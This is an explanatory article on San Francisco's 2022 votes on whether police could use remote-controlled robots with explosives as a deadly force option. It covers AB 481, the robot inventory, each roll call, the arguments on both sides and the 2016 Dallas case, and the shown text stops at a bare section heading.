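# San Francisco's 2022 votes on police robots and deadly force

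## The robots, the state law and how the city passes an ordinance

On 29 November 2022 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's eleven-member legislature, gave first approval to a police policy that would have let officers kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases. Protests and national press coverage followed, and on 6 December the Board replaced the permission with a ban, which became law. The dispute arose because a new state law, Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), required the San Francisco Police Department (SFPD) to get the Board's approval for how it used robots it already owned. The department had not asked to buy an armed robot.

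### The robots

The robots in these votes were uncrewed ground vehicles that a police officer steers from a distance. The officer makes every decision, including any decision to use force. In KQED's *San Francisco Considers Allowing Law Enforcement Robots to Use Lethal Force*, an NPR report, Paul Scharre, who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, stressed that police robots are not autonomous because a human still controls them. SFPD owned no autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

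The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023), which came out of the Board's votes, lists 17 department-owned robots of seven models, 12 of which worked.

| Model | What it is for | Obtained | Listed initial cost | Out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotec F5A | Heavy robot; climbs stairs, lifts over 85 lb, carries large tools | 2012 | $267,956 | – |
| Remotec F6A | Heavy robot; lifts 65 lb, has a probe for hazardous materials | before 2010 | not given | – |
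| Remotec RONS | Bomb disposal | 2017 | $147,704 | 2 |
| QinetiQ Talon | Bomb disposal, reconnaissance, hazardous materials | 2011 | $208,068 | 1 |
| QinetiQ Dragon Runner | Portable robot that fits in a rucksack | 2013 | $121,730 | – |
| iRobot FirstLook | Throwable robot; sends back video and sound before officers enter | 2017 | $106,551 | 1 |
| Recon Scout ThrowBot | Very small throwable robot with video and sound | 2012 | $9,840 | 1 |

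SFPD expected all its robots to last eight to ten years, and the F6A and the Talon were already older than that by the time of the votes. Three of the five broken robots were from the models it had acquired most recently. KQED's *Breed Defends New Policy Allowing SFPD to Deploy Robots* reported that none of the department's robots came from military surplus, although federal grants had paid for some.

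Police use the robots mostly for bomb work. Officers also send them into hazardous-materials incidents and places that are dangerous or awkward to enter, and sometimes use them during hostage negotiations. Heavy robots can approach a suspicious package while the bomb technician stays back, and throwable ones give officers a view of a room before they go in. Operators must first complete the FBI's six-week hazardous devices school, and must log every deployment.

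The policy allows police to use robots for much more than bomb calls. The permitted uses are training, "criminal apprehensions", critical incidents, "exigent circumstances" (emergencies that call for immediate action), executing warrants and assessing suspicious devices. The list neither permits nor prohibits force, and SFPD's first draft did not mention force by robots, so it was arguable whether robots could use it.

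Officer Robert Rueca, a police spokesman, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2022) that SFPD had never used its robots to attack anyone. The department also said it had never used one to deliver an explosive device.

After the first vote, the San Francisco Police Department (SFPD) explained in a press release, *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), how its robots might be used to deliver deadly force. The department said it owned no robot fitted with a lethal weapon and had no plan to fit any with firearms. In extreme circumstances, though, a robot could carry an explosive charge to a building that held a violent or armed person. The department said the charge would be used to break into the structure and to incapacitate or disorient the person inside, and acknowledged that it could injure or kill. In 2016, Dallas police had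 killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a robot of the same model as SFPD's F5A.

According to that statement, SFPD's general rules on force classed such a charge as an "intermediate" option, and moved it to a higher class only if it caused serious injury or death. The same act could therefore count as breaching a wall or as a killing, depending on the result, which helps to explain why the two sides described the proposal so differently. Rueca told Mission Local that the department had no specific plan for using lethal force through a robot, since the need would be "rare and exceptional". SFPD was asking to keep the option of improvising with bomb-disposal equipment, and had no weapon system to show the Board.

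### What AB 481 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 481 on 30 September 2021, and it took effect at the start of 2022. Its author, David Chiu, was then a state Assembly member. By the time of the votes he was San Francisco's City Attorney, and his office approved the form of the ordinance that the Board passed.

In *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), the California Legislature declared that the public has a right to know about the "military equipment" of local police and to take part in decisions about it. The Legislature defined the term by a list, so the equipment listed counts whether or not it ever belonged to an army. The list starts with remotely piloted air and ground vehicles and also includes armored vehicles, mobile command posts, explosive breaching tools, assault weapons, flashbang grenades, tear gas and launchers for rubber bullets. A city may add other items. Standard-issue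 service weapons are exempt.

The state law lists "weaponized aircraft, vessels, or vehicles of any kind" as a separate entry. SFPD listed its robots under the first heading and declared that it had nothing under this one. The Board therefore considered deadly force as one possible use of unarmed robots.

A police force must write a public document, called a use policy, that covers everything on the list. The policy must describe each type of equipment, including its quantity, capabilities, expected life and cost. It must also give the authorized uses, the legal rules that govern each use, and the training an officer needs. It must name whoever has independent oversight and state any enforceable penalties for violations. The policy must also explain how members of the public can complain and how the police will make sure they get an answer.

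The force then submits the draft to its governing body, which in San Francisco is the Board of Supervisors, and posts it online at least 30 days before any public hearing on the equipment. The governing body must take up the draft in open session and hear public comment. It may approve the policy only if it determines that:

- the equipment is necessary, because no reasonable alternative can achieve the same objective of officer and civilian safety;
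- the policy will safeguard the public's welfare, safety, civil rights and civil liberties;
- any equipment the police are buying is reasonably cost-effective compared with the alternatives;
- past use complied with whatever policy was then in force, or the police have corrected the failings.

AB 481's first required determination, that the city has no reasonable alternative, applies to the equipment and not to each use of it. A supervisor could believe that the city has no reasonable alternative to a robot for handling bombs, and also believe that police never need one to kill. AB 481 has no separate test for whether police need a robot to kill. The closest is its broad requirement to protect safety and civil rights. In *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), the San Francisco Board of Supervisors made all the required determinations in a single sentence that covered the whole inventory, from the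 robots to the command vans.

Within a year of approval, and every year after that, the police must publish a report on how they used each type of equipment, what it cost, what complaints they received and whether anyone broke the policy. They must hold a public meeting on the report within 30 days of releasing it. The governing body then reviews the ordinance, and if a type of equipment no longer meets the standards, it must either refuse to renew that type's authorization or require changes to the policy. "Type" here means a single manufacturer's model, so the Board could in principle withdraw authorization for one robot model and keep the others. San Francisco also requires SFPD to hold a public hearing before the report goes to the Board.

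These duties apply to local forces. State agencies must write use policies but need no governing body's approval, according to the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2024-DLE-13* (2024). The duties have not changed since 2022. The version of the law in force since January 2025 (State of California, *Government Code Section 7070* and the sections after it) differs only in how it describes acoustic and electroshock devices.

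### Why the law forced a choice

San Francisco had neither approved nor prohibited force by robots before 2022. The San Francisco Police Department said the new policy was its first to address the subject.

AB 481 does not mention killing by robot or require the Board to rule on it, but it does require a police force to get approval before using even equipment it already has "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". On a strict reading, any unlisted use is forbidden. Ruben Lopez, a SWAT lieutenant in Los Angeles, seems to have read it that way. His department had not sought permission for armed robots, and he confirmed to reporters that it would need authorization to deploy one, according to a story carried by Fortune (2022). But a force whose policy already allows robots in "critical incidents" could argue that it already has approval. Jennifer Tu of the American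 Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, was tracking the new policies across the state and suspected that most of them left room for robots to use force because they did not mention it.

If Supervisor Aaron Peskin had not proposed a sentence forbidding the use of robots for force, San Francisco's policy probably would not have addressed the question either. SFPD struck out his sentence and wrote one allowing it under certain conditions. The supervisors then had to choose between the two versions, and whichever they adopted would be the city's first rule on robot force.

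Supervisor Connie Chan, who voted to let the police use robots with deadly force, said that state law required the Board to approve the use of the equipment. AB 481 did require the police to get the Board's approval to keep using their robots, but it did not require the Board to approve every use they asked for. A week later, the Board approved the same robots but excluded deadly force.

AB 481 gave a governing body 180 days from the submission of a draft policy to approve the continued use of equipment that police already owned. If it missed that deadline, the police had to stop using the equipment until it approved. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2023), a slide presentation to the city's Police Commission, the department submitted its draft in May 2022. Even if it did so on the last day of May, the 180 days ran out before the Board's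 meeting on 29 November. Unless a revised draft restarts the 180-day period, SFPD should by then have stopped using everything on the list, including its bomb robots. A supervisor who disliked one sentence about deadly force therefore had a practical reason not to vote down the whole policy.

### Two readings and a signature

AB 481 requires approval by ordinance. In San Francisco, a resolution needs one vote of the Board, but an ordinance, which makes city law, needs two votes on the same text, at separate meetings at least five days apart. The first vote is called the first reading and the second is called final passage. If the state had allowed approval by resolution, the Board could have settled the matter on 29 November.

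An ordinance normally starts in committee. Mayor London Breed introduced this one on 24 May 2022, according to a later San Francisco Board of Supervisors ordinance on the sheriff's equipment. It went to the Rules Committee, whose three members were supervisors Peskin (the chair), Chan and Rafael Mandelman. They worked on it from July to November and then recommended it to the full Board, where an ordinance needs six of the eleven votes.

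If supervisors change the text at the second reading, they have to vote on it again at a later meeting. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Charter Amendment* (2026), a draft ballot measure on city contracting, reprints section 2.105 of the city charter, which contains this rule. The rule prevents the Board from passing wording it has voted on only once. It also means that supervisors can change their minds after the first approval, and opponents have at least five days before final passage to persuade them.

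On 6 December the policy came back for what should have been its last vote. The Board rewrote the sentence on deadly force, so the process started again. The amended text had its first reading that day and received final passage on 13 December. Accounts differ on what to call the 6 December vote. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* describes the reversal as happening at the second reading, which was the stage the policy had reached when the meeting began. The Board's file records the vote on the amended ordinance as a first reading.

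The ordinance then went to the mayor. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Legislation* page, a mayor has ten days to sign an ordinance, veto it, or return it unsigned, in which case it still becomes law. Eight supervisors can override a veto. Breed had publicly defended letting police use robots for deadly force, but more than eight supervisors had voted for the ban, and she signed it on 22 December. Most ordinances take effect on the 31st day after the mayor's approval, so the ban was due to start on 22 January 2023.

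## The official record: how the text changed and how each vote went

SFPD's first draft of the use policy, from May 2022, listed when officers could use robots and did not mention force. Two later versions allowed officers to kill with robots, and the Board gave first approval to the stricter one. By December, the city had a one-sentence ban on using robots for deadly force.

### How the permission got into the policy

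Peskin, the chair of the Rules Committee, tried to fill the gap by banning every kind of force with the line that robots "shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." A week later, according to Mission Local, the police crossed out that line and replaced it with a sentence allowing robots "as a deadly force option". They could be used this way only if the risk of death to members of the public or officers was imminent and outweighed "any other force option available to SFPD".

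The second condition is hard to parse, because a risk cannot outweigh a force option. SFPD presumably meant that the danger had to be too great for any other kind of force to handle. The sentence compared the robot only with other kinds of force, so it did not require officers to consider talking the person down. It also did not specify who, if anyone, had to approve the decision.

Neither sentence appears in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for the Rules Committee, which list formal amendments to the ordinance only on 11 July and 17 October. The robot clause was in the police policy, a separate document in the Board's file that the ordinance approved as a whole, so its wording could change without a motion. This may be why the minutes include neither sentence. The Board's minutes for 7 November show that an SFPD representative answered the committee's questions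 and that the members postponed their decision for a week.

On 14 November, the committee recommended the ordinance 3–0. By then, Peskin had accepted the police wording. That wording was still on file on 23 November, when a journalist quoted it in a request for police records (Koebler (2022), in *Surveillance San Francisco (San Francisco Police Department)*).

The committee had other disputes with SFPD over the same policy. The department at first left out 608 semi-automatic rifles, 64 machine guns and 15 submachine guns. It added them when Peskin objected, then removed 375 of the rifles, saying they were standard-issue weapons. A supervisor could therefore have voted against the ordinance for reasons unrelated to robots.

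### The roll calls

The full Board voted on the ordinance nine times in three meetings.

| Date | Question | Result | Smaller side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Ronen's amendment: police must try alternatives first | Failed 5–6 | For: Chan, Mar, Melgar, Preston, Ronen |
| 29 November | Peskin's amendment: police must try or evaluate alternatives | Passed 9–2 | Against: Ronen, Walton |
| 29 November | Peskin's amendment: only three commanders may authorize | Passed 11–0 | – |
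| 29 November | Ordinance, first reading | Passed 8–3 | Against: Preston, Ronen, Walton |
| 6 December | Delete the amendments of 29 November and add nothing | Passed 6–5 | Against: Dorsey, Mandelman, Ronen, Stefani, Walton |
| 6 December | Rescind that deletion | Passed 11–0 | – |
| 6 December | Delete the amendments and add a ban on deadly force | Passed 8–3 | Against: Dorsey, Mandelman, Stefani |
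| 6 December | Ordinance as amended, first reading | Passed 11–0 | – |
| 13 December | Ordinance, final passage | Passed 10–1 | Against: Dorsey |

### 29 November: a tighter permission

Hillary Ronen moved the first amendment. Peskin seconded it but then withdrew his second, and Myrna Melgar seconded it instead. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' minutes describe the proposal only as "modifications to the Use of Equipment Policy". According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigned against the policy, the amendment would have required police to actually try non-deadly options before using a robot to kill. The Board rejected only one amendment by Ronen that day, so the one EFF described is almost certainly the motion that failed 5–6.

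The amendment fell one vote short of passing. Shamann Walton, the Board's president, voted against it, although he later voted against the whole ordinance too. He may have opposed any rule that allowed robots to kill, however strict, but the minutes do not give his reasons.

Peskin then proposed his own amendment, which Ahsha Safai seconded. It kept the requirement of an imminent risk to life and replaced the awkward phrase about outweighing other force options. Police could now use a robot to kill in either of two situations:

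- they had used other kinds of force or de-escalation tactics and could not subdue the threat;
- they had evaluated other kinds of force and de-escalation tactics and concluded that these would not subdue it.

Only the Chief, the Assistant Chief of Operations or the Deputy Chief of Special Operations could authorize the use of deadly force by robot. Ronen asked the Board to vote on the two parts separately. All eleven members supported limiting authorization to these three commanders, while Ronen and Walton voted against the wording on alternatives.

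EFF reasonably objected that the word "or" between the two situations let police kill without first trying anything else. The amendment improved on SFPD's wording, since officers now had to consider de-escalation as well as force, and a senior commander had to agree. But it didn't specify how thorough the evaluation had to be, and the same senior officers could both make it and give the authorization.

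The amended ordinance then passed its first reading 8–3. Two days later, the San Francisco Police Department said the approval let it keep using its equipment as it had since acquiring it. This was only partly true of robots, because the department had never used one to attack anybody and the Board had just given first approval to a rule on when it could.

### 6 December: a deletion, a reversal and a ban

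A week later, after protests outside City Hall, Peskin moved to delete the 29 November amendments without replacing them. Six members voted for this and five against, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' minutes for 6 December. The Board then rescinded the vote, 11–0.

The ordinance's wording suggests what had gone wrong. On 29 November the Board had approved the police policy "with the following modification" and then set out the new conditions. Peskin's motion struck out everything from "with" onward. That would have left the Board approving the policy in the file, which still contained SFPD's sentence. On its face, the deletion would have kept the permission to kill by robot but removed the duty to consider de-escalation and the need for a senior commander's approval.

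The six members who voted for the deletion probably did not all want that result. One of them, Dean Preston, had voted against the ordinance a week before. Some may have assumed that, with the robot text removed, the policy would again not mention robots. The five who voted no probably did not share a reason, since Ronen and Walton had opposed the permission, while Matt Dorsey, Mandelman and Catherine Stefani were about to vote against a ban. Ronen made the motion to rescind. Anne Pearson of the City Attorney's office answered questions during the debate, but the minutes do not give her answers, so the explanation from the text remains an inference.

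Peskin next moved to make the same deletion and add the words "robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The motion passed 8–3. The Board then approved the amended ordinance 11–0, in a vote recorded in the minutes as not required.

These two results explain the conflicting reports. Fortune (2022) reported that the supervisors voted unanimously to ban deadly robots, while the ACLU of Northern California gave the vote as 8–3. The vote on the ban was 8–3. The unanimous vote was on the whole ordinance, which Dorsey, Mandelman and Stefani supported after losing on the robot clause.

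Five members who had voted for the ordinance with the permission in it now voted for the ban: Chan, Gordon Mar, Melgar, Peskin and Safai. Chan, Mar and Melgar had already supported Ronen's stricter amendment on 29 November. Peskin and Safai changed position more, because they had voted against her amendment and had moved and seconded the one that passed.

The minutes don't show why the five members changed their votes. The roll call would look the same whether they had changed their minds about robots or only wanted to calm the protests while a committee reconsidered the question. Their public statements are better evidence of their reasons, though politicians may choose the reasons they give to suit an audience.

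### Final passage and the duplicate file

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors gave the ordinance final passage on 13 December by a vote of 10–1, according to its minutes. Dorsey, who had voted for the same text a week earlier, cast the only vote against it. Mandelman and Stefani voted yes, although they had opposed the ban. Breed signed the measure, Ordinance No. 257-22, on 22 December.

The process had taken seven months. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) counted 11 public hearings and more than 43 recommendations on the policy. In a summary for the Police Commission, it listed two substantive changes. One was the "express prohibition" on using ground robots as a lethal force option, and the other concerned the authorized use of a long-range acoustic device, a powerful loudspeaker.

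Before the votes of 6 December, Peskin asked the clerk to duplicate the ordinance, and the copy became file 221242. The Board cut the copy down to the policy on remotely piloted vehicles and sent it to the Rules Committee. All eleven members supported both steps. Splitting the file let the supervisors approve the rest of the police inventory, with the ban on robots using deadly force in place, while keeping open the possibility of permitting it later.

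For that reason, some reports described the ban as provisional. KQED reported that the robot policy was going back to "the workbench" and that police could not use the machines to kill "in the meantime". Chan told KQED that the delay would give experts time to weigh in. But the ordinance set no end date for the ban, which would remain in force even if the committee never finished its work.

It is unclear what the committee did with the duplicate, file 221242. A 2025 Board of Supervisors resolution on police equipment still cited Ordinance 257-22 as the approval of SFPD's policy, which suggests that the duplicate had not led to a replacement ordinance. The committee could still have discussed the file without sending anything back to the Board.

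### One case under each version

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A man with a rifle has barricaded himself in a fourth-floor room above a crowded square and is shooting at the people below. Police marksmen cannot see him, but SFPD could send a heavy robot up the stairs with an explosive charge.

Under the department's first draft, officers could certainly send the robot, because the shooting is a critical incident. It is debatable whether the robot could carry the explosive charge. SFPD could cite its general rules on force, which allow officers to kill in some circumstances, and an opponent could cite AB 481's bar on unapproved uses.

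Peskin's original sentence would have barred officers from using the robot for any force against the gunman. The robot could climb the stairs and send back video, but it could not fire pepper balls at him, since that is also force against a person. Officers would have to get close enough to fire the pepper balls themselves.

SFPD's replacement text would probably have allowed the charge soon after the first shots. People in the square would have been at imminent risk of death, and the police could have argued that no other kind of force would reach the gunman in time. That argument would have been weaker if he had moved to a window and given a marksman a clear shot. The officers at the scene could have made this decision without calling headquarters.

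Under the 29 November text, the police would have had to call one of the three commanders and consider negotiation. But if they judged within a few minutes that the gunman would not talk and that an assault up the stairs would fail, they could have sent in the charge without trying negotiation or an assault.

Ronen's amendment would have required an attempt first. While the man is still shooting, more people may die during an attempt that the police expect to fail. Suppose instead that he has stopped shooting but keeps his rifle, and the crowd cannot leave. The police might still call the risk imminent, and they might be wrong that talking is useless. An attempt would then be less dangerous and could also save the gunman's life. The choice between Ronen's wording and Peskin's matters most in such a siege. If the danger had clearly passed, neither wording would have allowed the robot to kill.

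Under the final ban, the police could not send the robot to kill the man at any stage. They could still shoot him, because the ban covers only robots and leaves the general rules on when officers may kill unchanged. In practice, the police therefore lose an option only when a robot could reach someone whom a marksman or an entry team could not reach, or could reach only at great risk.

### What the ban covers

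The final wording forbids using robots only as a "deadly force option", while Peskin's first version forbade using them for any force against a person. The ban does not stop SFPD from using a robot for force that officers do not expect to kill, though other parts of the policy or the department's general orders might.

The San Francisco Police Department placed the ban in the policy's section on remotely piloted ground vehicles, directly after the list of permitted uses. The policy governs equipment acquired before January 2022. The ban refers simply to "robots", but its position ties it to the ground robots in that inventory. KQED's report that police could not use "drones" to kill was therefore imprecise if readers took "drones" to mean aircraft. The policy binds only the police, so the Sheriff's Department had to write its own.

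A later section of the same policy, on explosive breaching equipment, includes two "pan disrupters" that attach to robots. Each is a water-filled steel tube with a plug at one end and a shotgun shell at the other. A bomb technician fires it from a distance to break open a suspicious package. The policy explains the device only in terms of bombs, but the section's single list of authorized uses applies to all the equipment in it and includes "encounters with barricaded suspects", active shooters and hostage rescues.

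SFPD may bring a robot with a disrupter to the gunman's door and could use the device on a booby trap, or perhaps on the door. If officers aimed it at the gunman to kill him, the ban would apply, because they would be using the robot as a deadly force option. The breaching section does not repeat the ban, so a reader who looked only at its list of uses could miss it.

It is harder to tell whether the ban covers an explosive charge. SFPD's general rules classed one as an intermediate option unless it caused serious injury or death, and the robot section does not define "deadly force option". The ban covers the charge if the phrase means anything police know can kill, but if the phrase follows the department's classification, the charge counts as deadly force only after it seriously injures or kills someone.

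The broader reading makes better sense of the sentence, because a commander has to know before sending the robot whether the policy allows it, and can't know that if the rule depends on the outcome. The broader reading also fits the dispute that led to the ban, since an explosive charge was the only method of killing by robot that SFPD described in its statement after the first vote. But the supervisors did not write that reading into the text. Peskin's original wording would have been clearer, because a charge meant to disorient the person inside is force against a person whether or not it kills.

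## Public statements and past cases: the arguments and the week of protest

Wealth and Disparities in the Black Community, a local group that had campaigned on police violence for six years, told the supervisors that it had learned of the first vote on the robot clause only a few days beforehand, according to KQED's *In Reversal, SF Temporarily Bans Police From Using Robots to Kill*. A week after that vote, the clause was international news, with coverage by BBC World News, the Associated Press and El País listed in a press release from Supervisor Dean Preston's office, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. The SF Independent Journal reported that the podcaster Joe Rogan had derided the policy in a widely shared Instagram post.

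Two letters of protest reached the Board before its first vote. The city's Public Defender asked the supervisors to restore Peskin's original ban on robot force. The Rutherford Institute (2022), a civil liberties group based in Virginia, argued that the permission failed AB 481's tests of necessity and public safety. On 5 December EFF announced a third letter, signed by 44 groups, including the ACLU of Northern California, the American Friends Service Committee and a large public employees' union.

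The same morning, opponents rallied on the steps of City Hall. One of their signs read "We all saw that movie..no killer robots." KQED's *Critics of SF's 'Killer Robot' Policy Urge Supervisors to Rescind Approval* (2022) and the Associated Press both put the crowd at "dozens". Preston's office counted more than 100 in *Civil Rights, Racial Justice, Labor Groups Demand Supervisors Change Course*, and Valrey wrote of "a hundred or so people" in *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now*. The counts are compatible, and none describes a mass protest. Preston, Ronen and Walton, the supervisors who had lost the first vote, all spoke, and Preston's aide introduced the speakers, according to Aaron Swartz Day's *Transcription & Video/Audio of “No Killer Robots” Press Conference* (2022).

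### Why five supervisors switched

Gordon Mar was the first to change sides. On the day of the rally he wrote on Twitter that he regretted his vote, despite the added safeguards. He worried about the precedent for cities less committed to police accountability, and he did not think making state violence "more remote, distanced, & less human" was progress. He also doubted armed robots would make anyone safer.

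A supervisor could trust San Francisco's own commanders and still share Mar's worry about precedent. John Lindsay-Poland of the American Friends Service Committee raised a similar concern at the rally, saying that sheriffs elsewhere in California would copy the permission and that robot makers would see a market for machines that carry explosives. The first vote did attract attention in other cities, though not always as a model. Sacramento's police review commission cited it among the reasons for a proposed rule against the use of force by robots, according to a city document.

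Connie Chan and Aaron Peskin gave more cautious reasons. Chan wanted time for experts to weigh in. Peskin told 48 Hills on the eve of the vote that he would send the proposal back to committee, according to its article *Major pushback against killer police robots; will it be enough?* After the vote, he said the police should keep their robots for looking around and removing bombs while the "very controversial discussion" went on, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). Neither said that killing by robot was wrong. KQED, Mission Local and the Associated Press did not quote Ahsha Safai or Myrna Melgar, who also switched their votes, on the reversal.

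Mission Local reported that Matt Dorsey and Rafael Mandelman said nothing had changed since the first vote and the Board had already spent enough time on the policy. They were largely right about the policy itself, since the police had not revised their case in the week between the votes. But the public reaction had changed, and there was a new claim that the first vote was illegal. The outcry therefore very likely contributed to the reversal.

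But the five may not have changed their minds about robots. Preston told reporters at the rally that three of the eight supporters had voiced serious concerns on 29 November, and Chan, Mar and Melgar had all backed Ronen's stricter amendment that day. The American Friends Service Committee wrote, in an account published by the ACLU of Northern California, that supervisors already inclined towards a ban "got the public support they needed". Matthew Guariglia, an EFF policy analyst, thought that some members objected on principle while others saw that such a disputed text needed more work. Their explanation fits the votes, though both groups had campaigned for the reversal and had reason to credit public pressure.

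Mar's explanation is somewhat more credible because he had lost his seat in November and no longer needed to please voters. His defeat also made it easier for him to oppose the police. SFist's *Supervisors Undo Their Own Vote on SFPD Killer Robots* (2022) reports that most of the debate on 6 December concerned procedure, so it adds little evidence about motives.

### Did the first vote break the posting rule?

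On Sunday 4 December Preston wrote to Mayor Breed that SFPD had not posted the policy online 30 days before the public hearing, as AB 481 requires. At the rally he said that the department had posted it on a Friday for a committee hearing the following Monday, almost certainly the one on 14 November. The public could comment only in committee, he added, and the clerk had to turn away people who called in on 29 November.

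If SFPD had posted no draft before that Friday, it broke the rule. If it had posted earlier drafts in time, whether it complied depends on whether a revised draft needs another 30 days, which AB 481 does not specify. A strict reading would make it hard for a committee to improve a policy, since every change would mean a month's delay. Under that reading, the ban arguably broke the rule too, because the Board added it on 6 December and passed it a week later. A loose reading would let police post an uncontroversial draft in May and add permission to kill in November, which would defeat the purpose of posting.

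Preston received no clear answer. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022) record that a deputy city attorney took questions on 6 December, but contain no ruling on the posting rule. The closest thing to a reply is the San Francisco Police Department's later count of 11 public hearings between May and December. Those hearings gave the public many chances to discuss the inventory, but the count does not establish when the sentence on deadly force went online.

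Preston asked the Board to send the policy back to committee so that the public could comment. The Board sent back a copy of the robot section but passed the rest without waiting another 30 days. Some opponents cared little about the notice rule. Nicole Christen of the public employees' union told the rally that killer robots had no place in the city, whether or not the police had given proper notice.

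### The case for permission

Police Chief Bill Scott called a robot killing a last resort that could spare officers and bystanders. He was still arguing this on 7 December, saying that the alternative could be "sending an officer in on a suicide mission" (Symon, 2022, *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots*). Frank Ma, a former law enforcement official, told Symon that the ban would force officers to enter buildings without knowing where a gunman was. A robot's camera can help officers locate a gunman, and the ban still allowed police to use robots for that purpose.

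The department's main example was the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, in which a man fired on a crowd from a hotel room. Assistant Chief David Lazar cited it to the Board on 29 November. According to EFF, Preston replied that setting off a bomb inside a hotel would probably be a bad idea. That is a serious objection, but a small charge in one room could kill fewer people than a gunman who keeps shooting into a crowd. Time is a bigger problem for the example. A robot is better suited to a long siege, because in a shooting like the one in Las Vegas, officers would have to fetch the robot, fit an explosive to it, get a commander's approval and drive it to the right floor while people were dying.

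SFPD's other example was a suicide bomber. EFF pointed out that the robot's charge might set off the bomber's own explosives. A robot could still help if the bomber was alone, but officers would have less reason to kill him once they had cleared the area.

Catherine Stefani argued that the police needed military equipment because civilians had armed themselves with assault weapons, and she listed mass shootings. Dorsey, a former police spokesman, did not want San Francisco to become "a softer target" or to pioneer a restriction that other major cities lacked. But San Francisco would not have been the first, since Oakland's police had already agreed to restrict robot force. Lindsay-Poland, who was reviewing policies under AB 481, said that no other jurisdiction in California had authorized robots to kill, so allowing it would have been more unusual than restricting it.

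Supporters also pointed to human control. Lazar told the Board that trained officers operated the robots, and under the text of 29 November only three senior commanders could have approved a killing. The American Friends Service Committee called such approval "a perfunctory check", because it settled who in the department could decide but put no limits on their decisions. Senior approval would still have slowed a hasty decision and made a named person answerable for it, but it offered little to people who distrusted the whole department, as many opponents did.

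Mandelman thought this distrust was the real issue. He said the civil liberties groups had sensationalized the policy and seemed "just anti-police", which he considered bad for progressives. Walton answered that his opposition was "pro people of color", according to KQED's *Breed Defends New Policy Letting SFPD Deploy Robots That Use Lethal Force*.

### The case against

Many opponents argued that distance makes killing easier. Ronen said remote control would "remove the emotional impact" of taking a life, and Yoel Haile of the ACLU of Northern California told the rally that remote triggers are easier to pull. This is plausible, but distance can also make officers less likely to shoot. Officers often shoot because they fear for their own lives, and an operator in another building has no such fear and may have more time to think. The Rutherford Institute warned the city that officers who are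 in no danger might not get the legal immunity that courts often give to those who make split-second decisions.

The Rutherford Institute also argued that an officer watching through a camera understands less of the scene and has fewer ways to resolve it without killing. An operator might not notice that a man is trying to surrender, or that someone else is in the room. But the camera may give police their best view, for example when the person is behind a closed door. The objection is stronger when officers on the spot can see and talk to the person.

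Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, said police who need lethal force often have better options than a robot, because bombs can harm other people and damage buildings. He thought the added risk would be too great for many departments in populated cities (Har and Lauer, 2022, *Police can now legally use killer robots*). Ronen asked whether the manufacturers had designed the robots to carry explosives, and what training SFPD had for such an attack. Walton raised the possibility that a robot could malfunction or be hacked. The department had described its operators' training in bomb disposal, which is different from using a bomb on a person in an occupied building.

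Opponents also expected the exceptions to widen. Guariglia told the rally that police had promised to keep drones, armored vehicles and phone-tracking devices for extreme circumstances and then used them more and more casually. Lazar's best answer was that SFPD had owned its robot for 11 years and never used it for deadly force. However, the department had never had explicit permission to do so either. SFPD's text required an imminent risk to life, so the exception could widen only if officers stretched the meaning of "imminent". EFF thought they would, and said courts had often failed to enforce that standard.

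The ACLU of Northern California added that police already used force unequally across racial groups. Between 2013 and 2021, SFPD killed Black people at 9.7 times the rate for white people, and Latino people at 4.3 times that rate. The figures come from the database Mapping Police Violence and, according to the coalition's letter, are adjusted for each group's share of the population. They cover killings by any method but do not account for how often police encounter each group or what happened in each case, so they do not show how much of the gap is due to officers' bias.

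None of these deaths involved a robot, and the figures cannot show whom SFPD would have killed with one. They do suggest that if robots led to more killings, and police chose whom to kill much as before, Black and Latino residents would bear a disproportionate share of the harm. If a robot only replaced a marksman's shot, the disparity would stay the same. The argument about race therefore depends partly on the argument that robots make killing easier or more common.

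### Dallas, 2016

Both sides cited the one case in which US police were known to have killed someone with a robot. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police in downtown Dallas as a protest against police brutality was ending. He killed five officers and injured nine other people. Police cornered him in a building at El Centro College. After a standoff of several hours, the command staff agreed to use a remote-controlled robot, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*. Officers sent a bomb-disposal robot into an alcove where he was hiding and detonated a pound of C4 explosive, which killed him.

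KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting* reported that David Brown, the Dallas police chief, said he chose the robot because negotiations had failed. Outsiders could not check this claim. When a grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018, the authorities were still withholding the negotiation transcripts and ballistic reports, according to KUT's *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges*. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reported the prosecutor's explanation that a grand jury must examine every police shooting, so the referral did not imply that she suspected a crime. The grand jury's decision not to bring charges does not establish that the robot was the best choice.

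By Brown's account, the Dallas case would have met most of San Francisco's 29 November conditions. The chief made the decision, and police had tried to negotiate, which might have satisfied even Ronen's stricter amendment. It is less clear whether the risk to life was still imminent. Johnson had killed five people and was armed, but he was cornered, and officers might have been able to wait. The negotiation transcripts could help answer that question.

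The Dallas case therefore shows that police can improvise a way to kill someone with a robot, and that the kind of siege SFPD described does happen. It cannot show how often a robot would save lives, or how often police would misjudge the need for one. It also gives limited support to the fear that the practice would spread quickly. Lomax recalled a "spray of doom" in the six months after Dallas about how police would use robots, but he heard little more about robots being used against suspects until San Francisco's vote.

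### Explosives that were not meant to kill

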